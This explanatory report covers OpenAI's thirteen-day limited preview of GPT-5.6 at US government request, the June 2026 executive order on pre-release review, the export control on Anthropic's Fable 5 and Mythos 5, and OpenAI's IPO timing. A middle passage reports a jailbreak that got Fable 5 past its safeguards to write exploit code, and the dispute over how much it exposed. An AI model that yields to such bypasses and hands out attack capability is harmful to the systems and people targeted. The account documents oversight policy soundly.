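# OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 for US government review, and the timing of its stock market listing

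## What happened between June and December 2026

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6, a family of three AI models, to a small group of organisations whose names it had shared with the US government. It released the models to everyone else on 9 July. The Trump administration had asked for the restricted start because of security concerns. The models were good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps people who attack computer systems as well as people who defend them. In the same weeks, OpenAI was deciding when to first sell shares to the public. On 25 June, the day the government's request became news, The New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards waiting until 2027.

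In a pre-release review, the government gets access to an AI model and tests it before the public can use it. The review of GPT-5.6 consisted of briefings on the models' capabilities, tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a request to begin with a limited release. Few rules governed this process. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explained that President Trump had signed an executive order in early June calling for a voluntary framework that did not yet exist, and that the Commerce Department had just used export controls against two models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

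### The company and its draft S-1

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned its commercial side into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Such a company can make profits and sell shares like any other, but its charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Fortune reported that the restructuring gave the controlling nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, a stake worth $130 billion and left Microsoft with 27%. The Foundation also kept special governance rights over the new company, so people who buy shares in a listing would be buying into a company that the Foundation controls.

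An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before an IPO, a company raises money privately, mostly from funds and other companies. Afterwards, almost anyone can buy its shares, and it has to publish its results every quarter. To hold an IPO in the United States, a company normally registers with the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on a form called the S-1, which describes its business, its finances and the risks to investors. It can submit a draft confidentially first, so that SEC staff review it before competitors and investors see it. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets* (2026) points out that a confidential S-1 does not commit the company to an IPO, which management can still delay or cancel.

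OpenAI announced on Monday 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. It gave its reason for the announcement in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026): "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." The company had not set a date for its IPO. It thought the listing might be some way off because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company, but it wanted to be able to list sooner if that turned out better.

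Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a little more specific in a Slack message to staff the same day. He said he expected the company to go public "within the next year" and that many things could move the date within that range. The Information, a technology news site, made the message public on 10 June, and Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026) relays it. Read literally, his range ran to June 2027. It therefore included a listing in the first months of 2027, and he gave it to employees more than two weeks before the press learned of any request about GPT-5.6.

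The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* also reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called the model codenamed 5.6 a big step up from GPT-5.5 and said it might be released in June. The article covered both the model and the listing two weeks before the government became involved.

### The request of 24 June and the first reports

Altman told staff in a question-and-answer session on Wednesday 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners in a limited preview, at the federal government's request. The Information first reported this the next day, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said Altman had told staff he thought this was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. In a memo on Thursday, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer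 during this preview period" and that he hoped for a more general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well.

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on the security of computer networks, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises on science and technology. Neither licenses products. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* named both offices, citing an unnamed source, and described the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic applied to models that were already out. Axios also reported that Altman had discussed GPT-5.6 on the Wednesday with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government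 had tested and approved it.

Only two reports, The Information's and Axios's, have their own sourcing for the names of the two offices, and their reporters could have spoken to the same person. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) credits the detail to Reuters, but the Reuters item of 25 June, by Babu, credits The Information for all of it, including the offices. The core of the story is solid because OpenAI itself confirmed the request a day later.

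The New York Times reported on 25 June, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's advisers had given Altman two options for the IPO, according to a summary in Quartz (2026). The company could wait until 2027 and list at a valuation of $1 trillion, or list sooner at a lower one. Altman told them that anything below $1 trillion was a nonstarter. OpenAI had until then been preparing to list as early as the autumn. The advisers were cautious because of the state of the stock market, especially the falling share price of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had listed earlier in June. As investors reacted to the report, shares in SoftBank, the Japanese group that has committed roughly $65 billion to OpenAI, fell more than 12% the next day.

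The Information reported the staff session and the memo, while The New York Times reported the deliberations over the IPO. SiliconANGLE combined the two on the evening of 25 June and attributed the IPO news to Altman. After describing how he told employees about the GPT-5.6 plan that Wednesday, SiliconANGLE wrote that "at the same time" he said the company was leaning towards a delay to 2027. Taken literally, this means Altman announced both in the same session, which would naturally raise the suspicion that one had caused the other.

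The other accounts do not support SiliconANGLE's claim that Altman discussed the IPO at the staff session. Babu's summary of The Information's report covers the session, the memo and the two offices but does not mention an IPO, and neither does the Axios report. Quartz, citing the Times, reports that Altman talked about the listing with his advisers, not in front of the staff. Later in the same article, SiliconANGLE itself credits the Times with the news that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. The writer most likely combined two reports, or used "at the same time" to mean only "that week". The article is also loosely worded where it describes OpenAI as waiting until 2027 "rather than filing this year", since the company had announced a confidential filing on 8 June and only the public one was still to come. Altman may still have mentioned the IPO at the session, as staff with shares would have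 had good reason to ask. But the remark to employees about timing that several outlets document is the Slack message of 8 June.

The two articles also report different valuations for OpenAI in its most recent private funding round, $730 billion in Quartz and $852 billion in SiliconANGLE. The $122 billion difference equals the amount SiliconANGLE reports OpenAI raised in that round, so Quartz's figure almost certainly leaves out the new money, which SiliconANGLE's includes.

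### The limited preview and the general release

The limited preview began on Friday 26 June. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), introduced the three models. Sol, the flagship, was the strongest model the company had made at that point. Terra, the middle tier, performs about as well as the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the cost. Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The number in the name marks the generation and the word marks the tier, so that OpenAI can update one tier without changing the others. OpenAI charges by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. A million tokens of output cost $30 from Sol, $15 from Terra and $6 from Luna.

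Sol also came with two new settings. "Max" gives the model the most time to reason before it answers, and "ultra" lets it assign parts of a complicated job to subagents, which are other AI agents that it directs. OpenAI reported gains in coding, biology and cybersecurity, and officials were worried about the cybersecurity gains. The source who spoke to Axios said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, referring to the Anthropic model whose skill at hacking had alarmed Washington that spring.

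During the preview, trusted partners (the organisations with early access) could use the models through OpenAI's API and Codex, its coding tool, but the models were not available in ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

The public announcement is softer than the memo about the government's role. Altman had told staff that the government would be "approving" access, but the announcement refers only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI gave Roytburg and Nolan a fuller description, in which it shares names and the government gives feedback, yet they also wrote that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's help page for customers, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, is milder still, with "in coordination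 with the government" where the announcement has "at their request". These versions could all describe the same procedure, because sharing the list and getting it approved would have looked the same from outside if officials never objected to a name. The two would differ only if officials had objected to a customer and OpenAI had wanted to go ahead anyway, and none of these accounts reports such a case.

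The preview ended much as Altman had hoped. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch after further meetings and testing by CAISI. Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release the models publicly that Thursday. A White House official objected to the wording in a statement that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added to its story: "No such permission is required or granted."

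OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that the company also launched an agent that draws on a user's connected apps to produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. OpenAI published its full safety report on the models, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the same day.

How long the request delayed the models is less certain than the thirteen days suggest. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, writes that OpenAI had postponed the launch, which implies an earlier date. The closest the June coverage comes to such a date is Pachocki's possible June release. The request delayed the models by just under two weeks if OpenAI would otherwise have released them to everyone on 26 June, and by less if it had planned a staged start anyway.

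### The listing after July

After GPT-5.6's release, OpenAI still expected to list in 2027, as the Times had reported. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told an all-hands meeting on 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). On 4 November Greg Brockman, the company's president, told a Wall Street Journal conference in California that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was still trying to complete a private funding round, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

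People disagree about whether the review was voluntary, given what had just happened to Anthropic, and whether GPT-5.6's capabilities warranted holding it back from the public. They also disagree about whether the government's intervention influenced OpenAI's move towards a 2027 listing, or whether the two stories were only reported on the same Thursday by coincidence.

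## The administration's case: early access is voluntary and companies decide when to release

The Trump administration says OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back voluntarily. Officials asked for early access and an initial release to a small group of users. OpenAI agreed, then decided when to release the models to everyone else. Officials based the request on a security argument that even Anthropic, the company that clashed hardest with them over it, partly accepts.

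### Why officials want to see models first

Repairing software takes time because, after someone finds a flaw, the developer has to write a patch and everyone who runs the software has to install it. A large bank may install a patch in days, while a small hospital may take months. A general release gives attackers and defenders access on the same day to a model that can find and exploit such flaws, so attackers can exploit them before defenders have installed patches. If defenders get the model a few weeks earlier, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers start looking for them.

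Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (the June order) follows this reasoning. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2 gave agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to start strengthening federal networks. It required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government systems, to help state authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get better defensive tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The order's examples of these operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which have the least money for security. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse in which government and industry divide up the work of scanning software, confirm the flaws they find and distribute patches.

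*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says the administration is also concerned that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse the models. On 30 June CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. This comparison understates the administration's case for a head start, because a hacking model, unlike a nuclear weapon, can also help defend against others like it by finding the flaws that need patching.

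In mid-June, an unnamed official gave Axios the clearest indication of how long the head start should last, in remarks about Anthropic's Fable 5 that appear in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which could happen within a few weeks. The release dates roughly fit that timeline. The order's 30-day deadlines fell on 2 July, Fable 5 came back on 1 July and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. No official is on record as linking the releases to those deadlines, and agencies are very unlikely to have finished the work in a month. Still, the timing is about what one would expect if officials wanted a short delay rather than to keep the models off the market.

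The administration's argument has weaknesses even if early access is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarizes the order neutrally, notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

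### What section 3 of the June order provides

Section 3, on new models, gave officials 60 days (until 1 August) to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework for pre-release review.

The test measures a model's hacking ability. A model that passes a set threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the final decision on the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the Department of War. Officials may share results with developers "as appropriate", but developers have no right to see the test. A plausible reason for the secrecy is that foreign hackers would learn from a published test which skills worry the NSA most.

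Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", with protections for its trade secrets. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

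The 30-day window ends when trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public has to wait after that. OpenAI's thirteen-day limited preview, with its list of partners shared with the government, therefore corresponds to the stage after the window. A company that used all 30 days and then ran a preview as long as OpenAI's would reach general release 43 days after handing over its model. But the window is counted back from the date on which developers "plan to release", so the timetable depends on the company's own plan, which supports the administration's claim that companies decide.

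Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. White House officials rely heavily on this clause, and it does rule out reading the framework as a licence. But it limits only what section 3 authorises, so the government keeps its powers under other laws, including export controls. A company also could not enforce this clause in court, because section 5 states that the order creates no enforceable rights.

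According to a summary by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign a tougher draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners got it. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the limit in the signed order was 30. The signed version also explicitly included the Secretary of Commerce in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry and thought the two texts were otherwise much the same. He said there was still the old fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

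None of this was in place when the White House approached OpenAI. Altman told his staff about the request on 24 June, 22 days after Trump signed the order and 38 days before the framework was due. On 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 went on general release, the Congressional Research Service still listed both the framework and the threshold as due on 1 August. So unless the NSA had finished early and in secret, there was no official threshold for GPT-5.6 to cross. The testing itself was less new, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, access to major new models before and after their release. In June, officials added a request about who else could use the model in the meantime.

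### The export control on Anthropic's models

Anthropic was the first to limit a model's release over hacking, and it did so on its own initiative. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. It let only a handful of organisations use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). These partners were to use it for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the June order back to the Mythos announcement. Officials later asked OpenAI to start with a few partners, as Anthropic had already done.

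On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case, according to several sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

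The test case went badly within three days. Researchers at Amazon reported finding a "jailbreak", a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the report reached the government. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a second-hand digest of press coverage, relays a White House official's account that the NSA looked at the finding before anyone acted. Officials believed they had "proof" and urged Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily.

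Accounts of the phone calls on Friday 12 June conflict. A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had forced the government to act, and that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to this source, officials used the first call to ask Anthropic to pull the model within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem, and the company never refused to fix anything. Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before the Commerce Department used its legal powers.

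Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 that afternoon. It was an export control, which restricts who may receive a technology. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government cited national security, fearing that hostile users could get around the safeguards and reach the hacking abilities behind them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no specifics. It had seen a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds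 of millions of people, the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It still wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law and grounded in technical facts.

The two sides also disagree about how much the jailbreak exposed. Administration officials told FOX Business that it opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, and that Amazon and five other companies had found it. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to produce working attack code for only one flaw. Anthropic tried the same task on other models and all of them succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the United States gained very little by keeping this ability from foreigners.

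The evidence on this specific jailbreak favours Anthropic. The company is not neutral, but it named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison, and the officials offered no competing technical account. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and found both extraordinarily strong. The officials' best defence is that they had to decide within days of the launch, when nobody could be sure that the first vulnerability was the only one.

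Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). OpenAI's limited preview began the same day. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July, although Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organisations.

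The withdrawal was conditional on commitments that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed in a letter described by Sobhan. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet these commitments. Anthropic also promised designated officials expanded early access to any model that surpasses existing ones in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help them test it.

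The administration can reconcile the export control on Anthropic with its case. The control rested on a separate legal power. Officials imposed it after a release, in response to a specific report, and only once a request had failed. They lifted it when the company had made a fix. According to FOX Business, the departments involved felt that Anthropic could have avoided it by engaging more seriously. OpenAI did engage before its launch and never received a directive. But the White House made its request to OpenAI twelve days after the export control took effect and six days before it ended, so Altman knew what had happened when Anthropic hesitated.

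### "No such permission is required or granted"

OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions while CAISI ran its last tests on GPT-5.6. Axios then reported that OpenAI had permission to release the model. A White House official responded on 8 July that permission was neither "required" nor "granted", and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the June order's ban on mandatory licensing and described all the testing and meetings as voluntary.

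Legally, OpenAI was not required to get consent, because the June order imposed no such requirement and the Commerce Department had issued no directive about GPT-5.6.

"Granted" is harder to accept, partly because other officials had used the language of approval. FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a 30 June X post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" fits that case better than OpenAI's because Fable 5 had been under a licensing requirement for foreign users. But Altman's memo had also used "approving" in reference to the customers in the GPT-5.6 preview.

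Government records from that week support the same conclusion. The Office of the National Cyber Director had to list the documents it was withholding in a freedom-of-information case, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes that list. It includes 28 messages to AI companies, the earliest from 25 June, the day before the preview began. The messages identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model, using names from confidential customer lists sent to the office. The companies that received the messages are not identified. Some of the June messages could be about Mythos 5, but "pre-release" fits GPT-5.6 better because Mythos 5 had been out since 9 June.

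These records and the White House statement can both be accurate. Officials may have cleared the partners for the preview and left the date of general release to OpenAI, which may then have chosen 9 July after hearing that the tests had given no reason to wait. Axios's source could reasonably call that a green light, even if a White House lawyer could reasonably deny that it was permission. The difference would matter only if OpenAI had wanted to release the model against officials' wishes. Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that OpenAI needed the government's approval in practice.

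### The secret framework of August

Officials finished the framework on time. The list of withheld documents includes a seven-page text titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. On 4 August White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The White House has not published the framework, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who were briefed.

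Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes how the government would review covered frontier models, which are closed models (ones whose developers do not let others download them) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. During a review of up to 30 days, companies would limit their employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. These measures partly address the worry that sensitive material could become a target. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. A review of an early version could miss abilities that the developer adds later.

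This definition differs from the one in the June order, which was based on a measured threshold for hacking ability. According to Axios's sources, the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) said the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The classified test may define the terms more precisely, but companies that haven't seen it can't tell.

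Leaving out open models is also hard to reconcile with the security argument. Anyone can download an open model, including a hostile intelligence service, and nobody can recall it afterwards. A head start for defenders would therefore be at least as useful with open models as with closed ones, but the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

Even the participating companies have limited access to the framework's text. They commented on a draft, but at the August meeting officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they have been working largely from memory. In September they still had questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models. A White House official said the White House "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on putting the framework into practice.

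Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the text on 7 August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It narrowed its request later that month and reached an agreement with the government, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government nonetheless withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the records contained confidential business information and privileged advice. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments by early November.

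The grounds for withholding the customer lists and the classified test are easy to understand, but the grounds for withholding the rules are weaker. A letter to Trump from 28 organisations, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that he may have good reasons to hold back some parts but asks him to publish the standards and procedures. The signatories range from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for less regulation. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. The secrecy also weakens the administration's claim that the scheme is voluntary, because companies that aren't allowed to read the terms can hardly volunteer.

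### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a second voluntary arrangement, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

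The accord initially set no deadlines. The companies agreed on them on 3 December with a White House task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs and which adopted its charter in October. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

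These deadlines show that the administration can get companies to accept specific duties without a law, but none of them covers the question GPT-5.6 raised, which is when the public may use a new model. The technical controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. On release timing, companies still depend on the unpublished framework and on what officials tell them in meetings.

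## OpenAI's case: a short preview was the quickest route to general release

OpenAI objected to the limited preview in the same blog post that announced it. The company argued that a restricted start was worth accepting once, because it would get GPT-5.6 to everyone within weeks, but should not become routine. The predicted timing can be checked against OpenAI's releases since June.

### What OpenAI wanted and what it accepted

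OpenAI had planned an open launch. In its 26 June announcement, the company wrote that it believed in "broad access" and had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. The same day, Reuters described the preview as a delay to a full public launch. Altman told staff in a memo quoted by Axios that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that the company had told the government so.

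OpenAI went along with the request because it wanted to reach general release quickly. It called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and Altman had told staff much the same two days earlier. OpenAI also hoped to help the administration develop a "repeatable process for future model releases", so that the next launch would not depend on a last-minute request.

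One passage in the announcement suggests that the government was not alone in wanting a staged start. OpenAI writes that test thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gives this uncertainty as one reason for a "phased release". Read alone, the passage implies that the company chose the preview itself. OpenAI may well have had some staging in mind, since it also let selected customers try GPT-5.5 early. In that case, the government's request would have lengthened an existing stage and given officials a say in who took part.

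OpenAI had set out its views on government review before anyone asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. Altman went to Washington on 3 June, the day after Trump signed the June order, to argue for cooperation between government and industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026). The company backed voluntary government access for up to 30 days but did not want Congress to require approval for new models, according to Ground News' summary of the coverage, *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, called the order a "validation" of the company's efforts but worried about its classified tests.

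So OpenAI supported government testing but opposed government approval. Three weeks later it briefly accepted something close to approval for one family of models. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) interprets this as a way to avoid a more coercive outcome while keeping the freedom to object in principle. That seems right, because on 24 June Anthropic's two best models had been offline for 12 days and nobody outside the government knew when they would return.

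### Whom OpenAI says the delay harms

OpenAI objected to making the process a "long-term default" because it would keep "the best tools" from ordinary users, software developers, businesses, network defenders and partners abroad. The announcement does not explain how this would harm each group, but other details of the release give some idea.

Part of the harm to ordinary business customers was financial. The preview held back the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Terra, which is equivalent to GPT-5.5 at half the price. Until 9 July, customers outside the preview who wanted that performance from OpenAI had to keep paying GPT-5.5's price. Delaying Terra is also harder to justify on security grounds than delaying Sol, if a model of similar overall ability had been on sale since April.

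Some developers appear to have lost access to GPT-5.6 after they had started using it. When the models came out in July, Axios quoted Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, saying he "quickly started to go insane" after losing access. Pietro Schirano, the chief executive of the design company MagicPath AI, said he had been testing it "for months". Browne did not say when or why his access ended. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had given the models to early testers and then cut off those who were not on the list that officials had seen.

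The claim about defenders matters most, because the administration wanted to restrict releases in order to help defenders. A preview for about 20 partners gives them a head start, but it helps a hospital or small software maker outside the group only if a partner finds and fixes a flaw in software it uses. Security researchers had already made this complaint about the export control on Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, around 100 of them signed an open letter arguing that the control took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk.

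But OpenAI's own practice weakens this argument. On 10 August it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer hacking requests, only to organisations it had vetted through Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. The company therefore agrees that some abilities should go to selected users first. A general release in June would have helped defenders review code and write patches, but not do the most sensitive work, which OpenAI would still have reserved for approved users. For thirteen days, defenders lost only the everyday version of the model, which is a real loss but a smaller one than the phrase "the best tools" suggests.

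OpenAI told reporters on 26 June that it planned to widen the list the following week and include some international organisations, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. If OpenAI kept to that plan, foreign customers on the list had to wait about a week longer than the first partners. Anthropic's foreign customers fared much worse in June, because the export control barred them by law.

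### How the preview worked

The commonly cited figure of 20 partners comes from Bloomberg. The Stack, a technology news site, repeats it as 20 partners with access through Amazon's Bedrock, a service that lets Amazon's cloud customers use AI models from several companies. OpenAI's announcement mentions only its own API and Codex. The Next Web describes Bedrock as an additional route and gives about 20 as the total. The Next Web's account is more likely to be correct, since a company that wanted a "small group" is unlikely to have had 20 partners on Amazon's service and a separate group on its own platform. Either way, the number applies to the first days, before the planned expansion.

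The group was small by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the previous model, reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before that model's release. The GPT-5.6 preview began with a tenth as many. OpenAI has not explained how it arrived at the smaller number. Officials may have asked for a short list, or OpenAI may have kept it short because someone in government had to look at every name.

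#### How officials cleared the names

Altman wrote in his memo that the government was "approving access customer by customer", while OpenAI said in its blog post only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. Altman was explaining to employees, some of whom would have to tell customers to wait, why the company could not add a customer on its own. The blog post was public, and the administration had promised not to license AI models, so OpenAI had good reason to avoid the word "approve".

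According to WIRED, OpenAI's executives told reporters on 26 June that they couldn't share details of how the White House was approving customers. They said only that the company sent a list and got feedback on it. The feedback fits the memo's account better than the blog post's, because officials who only wanted to know the names wouldn't have needed to send any.

The records that the government later withheld from Protect Democracy also show that the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote back with the names it had cleared. Its message of 25 June probably went to OpenAI. If so, OpenAI drew up a list of partners, the office checked it and replied, and OpenAI then gave the cleared partners access.

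That leaves out most of what a customer would want to know. Neither OpenAI nor the White House has published the criteria for clearing a name, or said how long a check took or whether officials turned anyone down. A company missing from the list had no way to find out whether OpenAI or the government had left it off. On the available evidence, the memo describes the procedure more accurately than "shared", which is true but incomplete.

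#### What happened during the thirteen days

While CAISI tested the models and OpenAI's experts answered its questions in Washington, the company was also talking to much more senior officials. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) lists Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among those involved.

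Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not say what they were. They may have included stricter safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its safety report of 9 July that it was taking "a more conservative approach" and that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI did not say there whether officials had asked for this. If the changes were substantial, OpenAI spent some of the thirteen days improving the product, not just waiting.

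OpenAI also had testing of its own to finish. It told Roytburg and Nolan that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the safeguards before the launch. It also said in its announcement that the preview would show whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work, which a company can only learn from real customers. The preview lasted almost exactly two weeks, so either OpenAI fitted its testing into the time the government had asked for, or it would have needed most of that time anyway. In the second case the request delayed OpenAI very little, although it could have done the same testing after a public launch.

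### Was it the quickest route?

The prediction was accurate. Altman hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks" after the preview began, and it came thirteen days after that start and fifteen days after he told staff about the request. This was also early in the period OpenAI had promised, "the coming weeks".

A thirteen-day delay matters more to OpenAI than it would to a car maker or a drug company, because OpenAI replaces its best model every two or three months. The delay takes up a noticeable part of the time in which customers can use a model before a better one arrives. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, and the preview of GPT-5.6 began 64 days later. The preview added about a fifth to that interval, making it 77 days from one general release to the next.

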